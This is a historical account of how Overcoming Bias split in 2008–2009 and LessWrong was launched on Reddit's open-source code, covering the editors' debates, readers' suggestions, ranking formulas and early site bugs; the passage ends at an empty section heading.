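# The 2009 split of Overcoming Bias and the launch of LessWrong

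## Overcoming Bias before the split

The American economist Robin Hanson started Overcoming Bias, a blog about human reasoning and its errors, in November 2006. For a little over two years it was a group blog, and its editors accepted posts from several authors. Hanson and Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught theorist of artificial intelligence, wrote most of the posts. Between November 2008 and the spring of 2009, the blog split into two sites. Yudkowsky moved his posts to LessWrong, a new community site where readers could publish their own posts, and Hanson kept Overcoming Bias, mainly as a personal blog.

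The "bias" in Overcoming Bias is cognitive bias, the psychologists' term for a systematic rather than random error in human thinking, such as overconfidence or wishful thinking. In the blog's opening post, *How To Join* (2006), Hanson wrote that people also tend to believe, wrongly, that they have already noticed and corrected their biases. He proposed to spend a bit less effort on each particular topic and a bit more on the general question of how to be less biased. That question covered common patterns of error and self-deception, statistical methods, computer aids to judgement, and social institutions that might discourage bias. Authors could write about anything else as long as it illustrated a bias.

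Almost anything can illustrate a bias, and Overcoming Bias covered a wide range of subjects from the start. In the first month, authors asked why American academics lean left, whether suburbs are friendlier than cities, and why good storytelling in science fiction makes for bad forecasting. Hanson later conceded on the blog's *About* page that the topics had "drifted more widely" than the original theme.

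### The two main authors and their institutes

In 2008 Hanson was an associate professor at George Mason University in Virginia. He had come to economics late. According to *Robin Hanson*, a page on the prediction-market blog Midas Oracle that reproduces his own account, he took master's degrees in physics and the philosophy of science, then spent nine years working on artificial intelligence, statistics and hypertext publishing at Lockheed, at NASA and independently. He finished a doctorate in social science in 1997. He rates the prediction market, in which people bet on a future event and the price of the bet serves as a forecast, as his best idea. Between 2001 and 2003 he helped design one for the US defence research agency DARPA, and in 2003 the press and several senators attacked it. Hanson believes the row tipped his tenure case in his favour, because his colleagues liked seeing senators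 denounce him. Tenure then left him free to start a blog.

At about the same time, Hanson became a research associate of the Future of Humanity Institute, an Oxford University research centre led by the philosopher Nick Bostrom. The institute supported Overcoming Bias, and the opening post presented the forum as the institute's offering to the public, with a disclaimer that neither the institute nor the university endorsed the views in it. According to a version of Hanson's *About* page written some years after the split, none of the organisations behind the blog ever paid its authors to write, and the blog never sold advertising.

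Yudkowsky had no university post. He worked for the Singularity Institute, a non-profit concerned with advanced artificial intelligence, founded in July 2000 and later renamed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Issa Rice's *Timeline of the rationality community* dates the first message on SL4, a mailing list about superintelligent machines and other radical technologies, to 2000. According to LessWrong's account of its own history, Yudkowsky was repeatedly frustrated there by people who could not reason in ways he found obvious. He tried and failed to teach them Bayes' theorem, the rule of probability for revising a belief given new evidence. He then withdrew to work directly on the safety of artificial intelligence, made less progress than he had hoped, and turned to teaching the reasoning skills he thought such research needed, so that other people could join in. His aims for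 the blog therefore differed from Hanson's from early on.

Readers could enjoy the blog without knowing either institute. The blogger nameandnature (2008) recommended it to friends that October, writing that Yudkowsky's ideas about future machines might be far-fetched but that his posts were worth reading for their clarity and their "passion for reason". The blogger also thought that Yudkowsky, because he was self-taught, needed his commenters, who told him when he was repeating what others had already said or using a philosophical term in his own sense.

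### How posts and comments reached the page

Chris Masse's launch notice, *Overcoming Bias dot com*, reported that the site had 14 authors and that Hanson preferred to call it a "forum". Hanson thought of a blog as people sharing the work of writing for an audience, and of a forum as people talking mainly to each other while outsiders could listen and comment. He told a commenter that he had not started his own blog mainly because he missed the back-and-forth among nominal equals on the email lists of earlier years.

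Anyone could comment on most posts, but a would-be author had to email Hanson a link to a thoughtful essay on the subject. Later an editorial board of Hanson, Bostrom and Yudkowsky took over the vetting. Most contributors then had to submit drafts, which appeared once any one of the three had approved them. The board asked for short, direct posts with a clear thesis and some support for it, and it ruled out gratuitous provocation. A biography on the Alignment Forum, a website for AI safety research, lists Hanson as lead editor. The blog ran under his name on TypePad, a paid blog-hosting service, at robinhanson.typepad.com.

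Commenters disagreed about the board. One predicted that contributors who did not sit on it would drift to other blogs, because nobody enjoys needing approval. Others welcomed it, arguing that having to sift through half-baked material drives away the best readers.

Comments worked much as they did on other blogs of the period. They appeared in a single list ordered by date, so a reply could be thirty entries below the comment it answered, and readers couldn't vote on them. The software showed 50 comments per page, so busy discussions ran onto a second or third page. In the replies to Yudkowsky's *Whither OB?* (2008), a reader called Roland complained that good questions and new ideas got buried on those later pages. Commenters didn't need an account, but they had to solve a CAPTCHA each time. Those who did sign in ran into a bug in TypeKey, the service's login system, which showed them as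 logged in but published their comments without a name. Yudkowsky advised them to sign out and type their names by hand.

The only real way for an editor to act against a comment they disliked was to remove it. The opening post had asked for comments that were polite, on topic and not very long. Hanson's later rules limited comments to fewer than 500 words and said that one person should generally write no more than two of the ten most recent comments on the blog. In January 2009, a persistent critic of Yudkowsky reported that Hanson had removed three of the critic's comments and Yudkowsky had removed none. The critic still defended the practice, arguing that busy people would otherwise stop reading. Yudkowsky was less content with deleting comments, and told another regular opponent that he looked forward to voting the man's comments down instead.

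### A group blog with two main authors

Overcoming Bias always had more listed contributors than active ones. An early version of the blog listed 21, among them philosophers, economists and programmers, and the total eventually reached a few dozen. The *Overcoming Bias* page on LessWrong's old wiki lists the first 48 posts, from 20 November to 14 December 2006. Hanson wrote half of them, the programmer Hal Finney wrote nine, and Yudkowsky wrote five. Six other people wrote the remaining ten.

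In *Overcoming Bias After One Year*, Hanson (2007) counted half a million visits, more than 12,000 comments and slightly over two posts a day, or well over 700 posts. He also wondered whether he should be blogging at all. The blog was less of a conversation than he had hoped, even among the co-authors. He liked putting ideas out quickly, but blogging took time and he doubted that anyone would build on them. He decided to "split the difference" and cut his posts from six a week to three.

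In August 2007 Yudkowsky began posting every day, suspecting that a daily obligation would make him write faster. He called the experiment "a smashing success" on the *Overcoming Bias* page of his personal website (Yudkowsky, 2008). In December 2007 he reported that he had written 40,965 words of posts the month before, not counting comments. That is nearly 1,400 words a day, although the blog's editors had asked contributors to be brief. He said it felt like running up a mountain through concrete. He estimated that if he could keep it up, he would be close to a professional author's pace even if only a third of the material ended up in a book.

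In the same message he named the eight people who had written ten or more posts since the blog began: Stuart Armstrong, David Balan, Nick Bostrom, Hal Finney, Andrew Gelman, Robin Hanson, James Miller and Yudkowsky himself. Ten posts in a little over a year is less than one a month, but only five of the 21 people on the early contributor list had written that many.

Gelman's case suggests that academics with other outlets had little reason to post regularly on Overcoming Bias, with or without an editorial board. Gelman, a statistician at Columbia University, published most of his material on his own blog and also posted on several others. Gelman (2009) explained that he wrote for Overcoming Bias now and then because it was fun, "albeit frustrating", to address people with whom he probably disagreed about 95 per cent of everything. He felt that he was speaking a different language from most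 of the participants. The economist Justin Wolfers, another early contributor, wrote four posts, all in 2007, and later blogged at Freakonomics.

Outsiders sometimes wrote very popular posts. Kai Chang, who was neither an editor nor a regular, wrote the most popular post in the blog's history, "My Favorite Liar", about a professor who slipped one false statement into every lecture. But the blog could not count on posts like that, and it depended on Hanson and Yudkowsky for its daily material. In November 2008, one reader called it the "Robin and Eliezer show", with occasional guest hosts.

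Hanson and Yudkowsky wrote quite different kinds of posts. In Overcoming Bias's monthly archive (2008), each man has five of the last ten posts of August 2008. (Yudkowsky was posting about once a day, so Hanson's five over the same stretch suggest that he had not kept to three a week.) Hanson's are mostly brief. They report a finding, such as that a quarter of the fish in a New York sample were mislabelled or that fully certified teachers did no better by their pupils than others, and add a few sentences on what people really want from sushi or from schools. Yudkowsky's are long and build on one another. "Dreams of Friendliness", on why it is hard to build a machine that reliably does good, continues the previous day's post, which itself followed up an earlier one.

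That habit produced the Sequences, Yudkowsky's linked series of posts, mostly written for Overcoming Bias. Each series covers one large theme, such as the nature of evidence or the meaning of moral words. He meant people to read the posts in order, since later ones assume the conclusions of earlier ones.

Blogs are poorly suited to arguments that build from post to post, because the newest post appears first and a newcomer may arrive in the middle of an argument that began weeks earlier. One reader, nameandnature, had been working through the archives but could not tell what conclusion the series on morality was leading to. The chart Yudkowsky published of which posts depended on which gives some idea of the difficulty.

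### Autumn 2008

By then the blog had a large audience for its subject. *Whither OB?*, which Yudkowsky posted on 17 November 2008, put the traffic at over a quarter of a million page views a month. This is not directly comparable with Hanson's figure of half a million visits for the first year, because one visit can include many page views. Some readers came from Reddit, where users submit links and vote them up or down. One of Yudkowsky's few political posts, on the American reaction to the attacks of 11 September 2001, had reached the top of Reddit in late 2007. He was pleased but also uneasy, because he thought that political posts drew worse discussion and that people should learn to reason on calmer subjects first.

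The blog's contributors were tiring. In *Penguicon & Blook* (2008), Yudkowsky set out a timetable for turning his posts into a book, with a deadline of August 2008. He expected to spend at least two more months on the long series on rationality and perhaps a month or two on the future of technology, then write only short posts. At the end of August he still had one series to complete and another hard subject to begin. He told readers that he felt "burned". Posts were taking him too long to write, which left less time to recover and slowed the next one further. He allowed himself a break of at most a week, his first in over a year, and promised to post quotations every day during it.

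Hanson had doubted since the blog's first anniversary that blogging was worth the time. In November 2008 he planned to cut back once he and Yudkowsky finished a long-awaited public debate on whether an artificial intelligence could rapidly improve itself. Yudkowsky, who described himself as "way over schedule", was also about to stop posting daily.

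## Choosing what should follow daily posting

Yudkowsky raised the problem with readers in *Whither OB?*, a short post of 17 November. He would not stop writing altogether, since he doubted he could, but the end of his daily posts would leave a large gap. The archive on GreaterWrong (2008), an alternative site for reading LessWrong, has 33 posts by Yudkowsky for that month. A few were only meetup announcements and similar notices, but several take ten minutes or more to read. *Whither OB?* was one of five posts he published within about 35 hours.

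He saw three possible futures for Overcoming Bias. The editors could recruit enough authors to keep posting daily, let readers supply much of the writing, or close the blog and leave the archive online. He preferred a mixture of the first two.

### The options and the hybrid

Recruiting authors would have changed the blog least. Yudkowsky thought it would take about seven people able and willing to write a post a week. Readers would still find something new every day, the editors would still vet it, and nobody would need new software. But a weekly post means about 52 a year, and only eight people had written even ten in the blog's first year or so. Even in the enthusiastic opening weeks, only Hanson, Finney and Yudkowsky averaged more than one post a week, going by the list on LessWrong's old wiki. Yudkowsky also refused to lower his standards to fill the calendar, which made suitable authors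 even harder to find.

One reader's replies show how the plan could fail. The reader found the idea of seven weekly bloggers intriguing but wondered whether they had enough good ideas to be one of them. They had already thought of a couple of posts for the blog and never written them up. They soon added in a second comment that, on reflection, they really shouldn't commit to anything.

Other readers suggested ways to fill the gap without seven regulars. One proposed that the editors search the web for suitable articles, ask permission to repost them, and invite their authors to write more. The editors could also ask people who left good comments to turn them into posts. This reader admitted not knowing whether anyone was willing to do that much work. Another suggested that an editor summarise one or two experiments a week from the research on bias, because not every post had to contain an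 original idea.

The community format would have divided the work among many more people. Anyone could post to a forum, readers would vote posts up or down, and editors would promote the worthy ones to a front page. Yudkowsky said that neither he nor Hanson had time to vet a large number of contributions in advance. With voting, readers would do the first sorting after publication. The drawbacks were that bad posts would be public before anyone had judged them, and that readers might upvote posts for the wrong reasons.

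This plan also needed software that the blog didn't have. Yudkowsky wanted votes on posts, links and comments, better threading (so that replies appear beneath the comment they answer), and a quick way for readers to find new comments on posts they had flagged. He also wanted members to be able to find and meet others who lived nearby. He did not want a site that let people "throw sheep at one another", and he assumed that his readers, unlike the intended users of most new social sites, had little time to waste. The Future of Humanity Institute and the Singularity Institute had both offered funding if necessary, so he could consider paid software as well as free, though he didn't state an amount. Readers suggested many programs, including the code behind Reddit.

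Closing the blog would have required almost nothing beyond hosting. The editors would stop accepting posts, keep the archive online permanently and say, "It had a good run." Yudkowsky credited "Nick", presumably co-editor Nick Bostrom, with the argument that they shouldn't continue if the blog would slowly degenerate. One reader agreed that freezing the site at its height would be better than tarnishing it. Another pointed out that the posts stayed valuable for a long time because they weren't about politics or the latest Apple gadgets. But closing would have lost a large audience, and Yudkowsky felt that he and Hanson had built something that ought to be important.

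Yudkowsky therefore proposed a hybrid. Overcoming Bias would stay open, with fewer posts "of the same gravitas" and a standing invitation to new authors. He would also try to start a community site alongside it for readers' submissions and for shorter, more frequent posts, including his own plentiful links and other light material. He admitted that launching an online community of rationalists, people who work at reasoning better, felt premature.

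The November 2008 plan already involved two sites, but Yudkowsky divided them by how serious the posts were, not by author. His own serious essays would presumably have stayed on Overcoming Bias next to Hanson's. The blog would no longer have had to publish daily, so the hybrid removed the need for seven weekly authors. But Hanson and Yudkowsky both wanted to spend less time on blogging, and the hybrid gave them a second site to look after. It also depended on readers having something worth posting.

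### Kai Chang's story as evidence

Yudkowsky cited the success of Kai Chang's *My Favorite Liar* as evidence that they did. Chang's finance professor, "Dr. K", told his class on the first day that every lecture would contain one lie and that their job was to catch it. The early lies were obvious, but most of the class missed the later ones. When nobody spotted the lie, the students had to work it out among themselves before the next lecture. After the hardest lecture of the course, they spent a weekend combing their notes and offered several theories, all wrong. Dr. K then revealed that the lecture had contained no lie, and that the lie was his statement on the first day that every lecture would have one.

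Yudkowsky asked readers to imagine that a tenth of them each contributed a single story as good as this. If the blog had only 4,000 regular readers, that would supply 400 posts, enough for more than a year at one a day. The community plan could therefore work with many people who had one good idea each, instead of relying on a few who never ran out of ideas, as the seven-author plan did.

But one hit is weak evidence that a tenth of the readers could do the same. Yudkowsky had picked the most popular of many hundreds of posts, which shows how well an outsider's best work can do but is little evidence of how well the average post would do. Chang had also practiced the story. In *My Lecture Will Contain One Lie* (2006), published almost two years before *Whither OB?*, a blogger who knew Chang wrote that Chang had told it "for the third time over noodles" the day before, and was glad that he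 had finally blogged it. Asking each reader for one post could still work, since many people have an anecdote they have polished on their friends, but the need for such practice makes it risky to expect a steady supply.

The story was also very different from the posts that Overcoming Bias needed to replace. It is a short, funny memory with a moral, and people can enjoy it without having read anything else on the blog. Its success is little evidence that readers could write an argued essay, let alone one that builds on ten earlier essays.

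Much of the story's popularity also came from outside the blog. One commenter on *Whither OB?* had submitted it to Reddit, where it received 1,050 votes, a large number for the site at the time. Phil Plait, in *Lying for skepticism*, recommended it to readers of the science magazine *Discover*. Scott Berkun, in *Why Teachers Should Lie (to promote critical thinking)*, noted that the critic Neil Postman had proposed much the same classroom method in 1995. Years later, the website of the newspaper *China Daily* still offered the story to English learners, as Chang's *说假话的老师* (2015). Hits like this show that a story spreads easily, but not that the people who came for it wanted to read the rest of the blog or write for it.

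Another difficulty with using the story as an argument for opening the site is that Chang had managed to publish it on a blog with editors. Yudkowsky's case therefore rested on a guess about how many similar stories readers had never sent in, which he had no way to count.

### What the readers wanted

*Whither OB?* drew 53 comments. The most common response was that the blog didn't need a new post every day. More than a dozen readers said they would be content with fewer, and several would have preferred it. One was reading the archive more slowly than Yudkowsky was adding to it. Another had to set time aside to clear a backlog, and a third would keep following the blog even at one post a month. (Not everyone had this trouble. One reader had spent two weeks of free time going straight through the archive, and couldn't understand what was keeping the others.)

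These replies weakened the case for recruiting seven authors, which was mainly meant to maintain the daily schedule. But they came from readers devoted enough to comment on the blog's future, and casual visitors might have stopped reading a quieter site without saying so.

Readers were much more worried about voting. Several pointed to Reddit and to Digg, a site where users voted news stories onto the front page. One argued that letting the community choose content works well in a small, involved group but goes wrong as the group grows. CNN Money, in *What if Digg looked like America?* (2006), had similarly argued that if every American used Digg, its top stories would look like the front page of any large news site, so its real strength was keeping its community to a particular size and relevance.

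Other readers worried about groupthink, which can set in even if a site stays small. One complained of fifty topics on the same issue and of threads that asked for votes from anyone who disliked President Bush. GroupLens' *reddits conscience*, by researchers on recommender systems, described the same pattern in communities that largely agree on an issue, where only articles with the "correct" view get many votes. Showing each user a personal selection might help, but it would also make it easier for people to talk only to those who agreed with them.

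A reader called Abigail described how a determined group could exploit the votes. A member could post that the main obstacle to rational thinking is the temptations of Satan and the remedy is to read the Bible, and all the member's friends could vote for the post. Another reader replied that every system has its worst case. This reader argued that anonymity would help the same troublemaker avoid detection, and that without votes it would be harder for everyone else to find the sane posts.

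Yudkowsky's design offered some protection here, because votes alone would not put a post on the front page without an editor promoting it. That still left the rest of the forum and all the comments to the voters, and some readers wanted human moderators there too. One recommended following MetaFilter, a discussion site with "three (and a half)" moderators and a separate public area for arguing about the site itself. Another thought that members should vote on rules and leave moderators to enforce them. This reader cited Hacker News, a discussion site popular with programmers, where members had sensibly voted to ban election stories when the administrator, Paul Graham, asked them whether to do so.

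The readers who most wanted a forum were those who felt they had nowhere to speak. Roland, who had complained about buried questions, asked where the "lower rank people" could put their questions and new ideas. Someone who didn't understand what a prior was (in Bayes' theorem, the probability one assigns before seeing the evidence) could start a new discussion, and other readers could answer, saving Yudkowsky the time. Roland wanted editors to promote the important posts to Overcoming Bias and keep all the discussion in the forum, so that busy readers could ignore everything else. An unofficial forum already existed, but its supporters thought it would never draw many people without the blog's backing. Other readers suggested more ambitious uses, such as exchanging rationality exercises and reporting what they had learned, or forming local groups to press governments and companies to base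 decisions on evidence.

One reader then proposed a more elaborate system with two forums. A "benign dictator" would pick posts for the blog from an invitation-only forum, and people could earn an invitation to it from an open one. Bo, another commenter, couldn't imagine a system of tiers that did not turn into a competition for status. The thread also contained a possible solution, which was to give the blog and the community site different purposes instead of different ranks.

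One reader favored fees and real names, citing Something Awful, a comedy site whose forum charged people to post and kept the money if it banned them. The reader argued that a small fee would put off time-wasters and that people using their real names would be slower to damage their own reputations. The same reader thought complete anonymity could also work, but that the worst arrangement was the usual one in between, where people become heavily invested in an invented online personality. Another commenter, Cameron, suggested hiding every name but displaying each person's karma, a running total of the votes received, so that readers would know how far the community trusted an author without knowing who it was. Nick Tarleton objected that readers could not then choose for themselves whom to pay attention to.

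### Whether enough people would write

None of these rules could produce good writers, and some readers doubted that any could be found. One, who came mainly for Yudkowsky and to a lesser extent for Hanson, would have been delighted to find "other Eliezers out in the wings" but doubted that such people had been waiting for Overcoming Bias to become "a mob-rule forum" before they started posting. Another admitted to being unable to write posts of the blog's quality. A third predicted that a community site would attract people who considered themselves rational and had no sincere wish to improve.

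The blog's history strongly supported this objection. Overcoming Bias had invited contributions for two years and offered a large audience, yet two men still wrote most of its posts. If editorial approval had been the main obstacle, contributors who had little or no trouble getting published should have written more, but most of them wrote only a handful of posts.

Still, the objection was stronger against the seven-author plan than against a community site, which wouldn't need another Yudkowsky if enough members wrote an occasional good post. A change of format could also remove some people's reasons for not writing. One commenter thought that people with good ideas might be reluctant to submit them to editors. The reader who had briefly considered joining the seven had no personal blog because keeping one up would take too much time. Nobody in the thread could tell how many such people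 there were without letting them post.

The *Timeline of the rationality community* dates the domain name lesswrong.com to 10 December 2008, 23 days after Yudkowsky asked his readers what should follow daily posting.

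## Building the site on Reddit's code

In November 2008, Yudkowsky asked for software with voting, threaded comments, a quick way to find new comments and a way for members to meet others nearby. In January 2009 he told readers that the new site would use Reddit's source code. He didn't explain why he had passed over the alternatives, most of which his readers had named in November.

### The candidates

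Scoop was the only program Yudkowsky had named himself. It ran Kuro5hin, a site where members voted on each other's articles, and Daily Kos, a large American political blog where any member could keep a "diary". This was close to what he had in mind, a front page with readers' posts beneath it. But one reader reported that Daily Kos was planning to replace Scoop with its own engine, so LessWrong would have adopted Scoop just as one of its biggest users was leaving. The same reader liked the diaries as a way of involving people but expected them to be worse than the posts on Overcoming Bias.

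Another reader thought Slash, the program behind the technology news site Slashdot, met the criteria. Slashdot had threaded comments with scores, but its editors chose the stories, and only a rotating group of users could score comments. Yudkowsky wanted every member to be able to vote on both posts and comments.

Conventional forum software was good at showing people what was new, because it moved discussions with new replies to the top of the list, but it usually had no voting. The reader who recommended Vanilla, a free forum program, didn't mind the lack of voting and wanted strict rules and excellent moderators instead. Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers that had opened a few months earlier, had voting but was built for questions with answers. The reader who suggested it didn't know whether its owners would ever release the code.

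Hacker News had the best reputation of the voting sites, even among readers who disliked voting. Its code was also open, but it was written in Arc, a little-known programming language that Paul Graham had released only in January 2008. Yudkowsky took ideas from Hacker News rather than its code, and said that LessWrong might adopt some of its "hacks regarding karma thresholds". One sceptic replied that Hacker News was good only because it was still unpopular, and called this "security through obscurity".

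A commenter argued for Reddit because they thought there was "no better commenting system on the web", and pointed out that its code was now open. They wrote that customising the code could be a worthwhile place to start.

| Software | Voting | Threaded replies | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scoop | Posts and comments | Yes | Daily Kos was planning to leave it |
| Slash | Comments, by selected users | Yes | Editors chose the posts |
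| Vanilla and similar forums | Usually none | Usually not | No sorting by quality |
| Hacker News | Posts and comments | Yes | Few programmers knew Arc |
| Stack Overflow | Questions and answers | No | Code not available |
| Reddit | Posts and comments | Yes | Made for sharing links |

Reddit's code therefore met the requirements for voting and threading, and it was written in a language that many programmers could read. It did much less to meet the other two requirements. Soon after LessWrong opened, one member complained that the tree of replies made conversations even harder to follow than on Overcoming Bias, since new comments could appear anywhere in it. Several members asked for a flat list, highlighting of new comments, or a notice when somebody replied to them. Another asked for a map of members based on the locations in their profiles. Tricycle, the company that built the site, later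 added a feature for announcing meetups.

### What Reddit had released

Reddit published its code on 18 June 2008. The company then belonged to the magazine publisher Condé Nast, had a team of five, and drew 4.5 million visitors a month, according to BetaNews' *Reddit opens everything plus the kitchen sink to the OSS community*. In the announcement, part of which the blog Laughing Squid reproduced, the team invited the public to download the code and submit improvements. Reddit explained on its developers' wiki that an unusually large share of its users were programmers, and that its success had "less to do with our technology" than with its community. If that was right, Reddit gave away little by publishing the code, since anyone who copied it would still have to find a community. LessWrong was better placed than most sites built on the code because it could start with the readers of Overcoming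 Bias.

Reddit released its code under the Common Public Attribution License. Willison (2008) noted in *Reddit release their codebase* that Facebook had used the same licence for a recent release of its own. Many open-source licences require people to share their changes only if they distribute copies of the program, so a website operator can avoid sharing them because visitors use the program without receiving a copy. Under Reddit's licence, however, anyone who ran the code publicly had to publish their changes and make clear that the site was running Reddit's code, according to a summary from Reddit that Hedengren quoted in *Reddit Goes Open Source*. LessWrong could therefore use the code for free but had to make its own version public. Its developers published that version on GitHub, a site for sharing source code, and described it there as a fork of Reddit's, meaning a separate copy developed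 independently.

In return they got a working site with user accounts, votes, karma, threaded comments, private messages and several ways of sorting. The program was written in Python and used Pylons, a framework for building websites, and SQLAlchemy, a toolkit for working with databases. A SQLAlchemy developer who examined the release in *Reddit.com Goes Open Source* (2008) knew of no busier site that used either one, so the readers of Overcoming Bias were unlikely to overload the software.

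BetaNews reported that Reddit's release left out the code against cheating and spam, from which cheats could have learned what to avoid. LessWrong thus received Reddit's voting system without its defences, although readers had warned in November about groups of friends voting for each other. One of them had recommended the programmer Raph Levien's "attack resistant trust metrics", which limit how much influence a crowd of fake or friendly accounts can gain. The same reader wondered why so few sites had explored the idea.

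In the early weeks, each comment earned its author a point of karma, which the author kept even after deleting the comment. One member noticed that a spammer could get as much karma as they wanted, without help from friends, by repeatedly posting a comment and deleting it a second later. Reddit's missing code might not have caught this, because the problem was in LessWrong's scoring rule, which Tricycle later changed.

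### From a link site to a blog

People used Reddit mainly to submit titled links and discuss the linked pages underneath. A blog post also needed a body, which might run to thousands of words and include quotations, lists and pictures. Wes Moore, the Tricycle developer who built the site, described the changes to Reddit's code in a 2011 email thread, *Re: LessWrong codebase*, after a member, John Salvatier, asked how the program worked. Moore wrote that most of the changes concerned the site's appearance and features specific to LessWrong, such as "the concept of an Article". In general, he thought the codebase "isn't hugely different from Reddit".

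Laurent Bossavit, another programmer in the thread, inferred from the long list of recorded changes that LessWrong's code had evolved much more than Reddit's had since the split. The two views are compatible, because the list shows how often programmers saved their work, and a few hundred small repairs can leave a program's structure mostly unchanged.

Members wrote articles in TinyMCE, a ready-made visual editor that shows the text roughly as readers will see it. Comments kept Reddit's plain box, in which people typed symbols to mark italics or links. Both had faults. Authors indented a quotation in the editor and found it unindented on the page. In comments, the software silently renumbered lists, so anyone who started with "point 0" ended up referring to the wrong point. Links in comments also broke if the web address contained a closing bracket.

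Drafts caused more confusion. Authors could save an article either to a private drafts area or to LessWrong itself, and the two results looked almost the same on the screen. One member waited three hours for reactions to an article that nobody else could see. Another eventually worked out that publishing a draft meant clicking "Edit", even when the text needed no editing. Others saw their drafts in the site's list of recent posts and worried that they were already public. A newcomer who found only the drafts area on the menu asked whether this was a mistake, but the site deliberately required a certain amount of karma to publish.

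LessWrong also needed a way for editors to promote posts, because on Reddit votes and time alone decided what reached the front page. According to *About Less Wrong* (2009), Yudkowsky's guide for new members, the editors considered popularity as well as new content, clear argument, good writing and importance.

Readers liked the visual design, at least. One wrote that there was "not a pixel out of place". Not everyone approved of replacing Reddit's arrows with the words "Vote up" and "Vote down", though. One reader who wanted the arrows back had spent their first few seconds on the site wondering why they could only vote down.

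Reddit's code required commenters to have an account, which Overcoming Bias had not. Yudkowsky warned in January that anonymous comments "may go away briefly". He thought they mattered for attracting new people and hoped to restore them. In the meantime, members would solve a CAPTCHA once, when they registered, instead of before every comment. One reader suggested a shared account called "anonymous" with a public password. Another had seen this tried on Reddit, where someone created a shared account for confessions. People posted some good stories, but a few hours later a vandal logged in and deleted them. This reader concluded that a shared account could work only if its users could not edit or delete anything.

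### How votes and time set the order

Reddit's best-known way of sorting is called "hot". It gives each post a number based on its votes and its time of publication, and puts the highest number first. alfg (2012), in *Reddit ranking algorithm*, copied out the calculation from the published code:

$$\text{hot} = \log_{10}\bigl(\max(|s|, 1)\bigr) + \operatorname{sign}(s) \cdot \frac{t}{45000}$$

Here *s* is the number of upvotes minus the number of downvotes, and *t* is the number of seconds between a fixed moment in December 2005 and the post's publication. The sign of *s* is 1 if *s* is positive, 0 if it is zero and −1 if it is negative. Because of the logarithm, raising *s* from 1 to 10 helps a post exactly as much as raising it from 10 to 100. Because 45,000 seconds is 12.5 hours, a post gains one point over another for every 12.5 hours it is newer.

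Three posts show how this works. To keep the numbers small, the time part in the table starts from zero on Monday at 08:00.

| Published | Net votes | Vote part | Time part | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monday 08:00 | 100 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Monday 20:30 | 10 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Tuesday 09:00 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 2 |

All three tie. One more vote would put Tuesday's post ahead of a post from the previous morning with 100 votes.

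LessWrong probably started with the same constant. Moore did not mention the ranking among his changes, and *Sorting*, by mitodl, a software group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology that also built on Reddit's code, gives the same 12.5-hour interval. But Moore's list was short and may have left out a change to a single number.

If LessWrong did keep Reddit's formula, posts dropped down the ranking very quickly for such a small site. Reddit needed to clear away old links quickly because new ones arrived all day. In the spring of 2009, a LessWrong post might have 17 points, which would keep it above new posts with a single point for about 15 hours. Readers can easily take longer than that to get to a careful essay.

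The formula also seems to explain a complaint about comments. In *Less Wrong: Progress Report* (2009), Yudkowsky wrote that with threaded, rated and sorted comments, the first one a reader encountered would be "something highly intelligent". A reader called Hal sorted the comments on a popular post by "Popular" and found that the top comment was a few hours old, with one point and no replies. Nobody in the discussion could say for certain what "Popular" meant. One person guessed that it counted upvotes and ignored downvotes. Years later, another member noticed that the web address changed to "hot" when they chose "Popular". If "Popular" used Reddit's formula, Hal's result was normal, because a comment written 30 hours after another starts 2.4 points ahead in the ranking, and the older one would need more than 250 votes to catch up.

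The formula also let one or two downvotes push a post with few votes far down the ranking. At noon Greenwich time on 11 March 2009, the time part for a new post was about 2,283, which was also the post's score because it started with one vote. One downvote brought both its net votes and its score to zero, below every post with a positive score since 2005. A second downvote took the score to −2,283. Among posts with negative scores, the logarithm raised the more unpopular ones. In the later version that Miller analysed in *Deriving the Reddit Formula*, the sign applies to the vote part instead, so a downvoted post drops slightly but still ranks higher for being new.

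On Hacker News, the lead an item gains from extra votes grows as items age, whereas on Reddit it stays fixed at 12.5 hours for each factor of ten. *Inside the news.yc ranking formula* (2009) gives the Hacker News calculation, leaving out penalties, as (points − 1)^0.8 / (age in hours + 2)^1.8. A ten-point item that is two hours old ties with a 100-point item that is nearly ten hours old. When the ten-point item is ten hours old, it ties with a 100-point item that is about 33 hours old. This formula would have suited essays better, but Hacker News has to recalculate its scores as time passes, while Reddit's score changes only when someone votes.

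LessWrong later adopted a better method of sorting comments, which Reddit had introduced in October 2009. As members explained in *new best comment sorting system*, sorting by total score favours early comments, because they have had more time to collect votes. The new "Best" setting ranks each comment by a cautious estimate of the share of all readers who would vote it up, allowing for how few have voted. By the usual statistical formula (the lower end of a 95 per cent Wilson interval), a comment with ten upvotes and one downvote gets 0.62, one with 40 upvotes and 20 downvotes gets 0.54, and one with a single upvote gets 0.21. Age plays no part, so a good late comment can rise quickly. A contributor called John Simon did the work and Moore integrated it. This was necessary because LessWrong ran on a fork of Reddit's code, so it received Reddit's improvements only when someone brought them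 over.

### Building it, and the first bug reports

Moore joined Tricycle in January 2009 and started on LessWrong straight away. According to Bossavit, LessWrong's code diverged from Reddit's just after 8 January. In *My First New Site is Live*, Moore described the job as turning Reddit's code into "a kind of community blogging platform with voting and karma". It was his first Python project, his first significant open-source project and, apart from personal sites, the first website he had worked on from start to finish.

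In January, Yudkowsky had announced that the remaining work would "theoretically" take one to two weeks. The site went live on a Thursday in late February, at least a week or so later than that. This was still fast for Moore, who was learning the language on the job, and he could hardly have done it if he had needed to write the voting, accounts and threading himself.

The launch went well after what Moore called an initial hiccup, in which a "questionably named" user posted off-topic material. But one of the first posts asked readers for bugs, problems and feature requests, and Moore reported that they had "inundated" it with all three. The search box led to Tricycle's private test site. The image at the top of the page was nearly 400 kilobytes, a lot to download in 2009. The site didn't tell people when they had typed the wrong password or what was wrong with an invalid username.

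Another fault affected karma. One member had proposed renaming the scoring system and received only downvotes. A few days later, their karma was 4,294,967,293. Computers often store whole numbers in 32 bits, which allow 4,294,967,296 different values. If a program can't represent negative numbers, a total that falls below zero wraps around to the top of the range, like a car's mileage counter turned backwards, so −3 becomes 4,294,967,293. Another member's total was 437 more than 4,294,967,296, which is too large for 32 bits. Bossavit's description of the code suggests why. The program stored no overall total, and added up the karma from articles and comments whenever someone asked for it. If one of the two was negative and had wrapped around, adding a larger positive number would give this kind of result.

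### The call for volunteers

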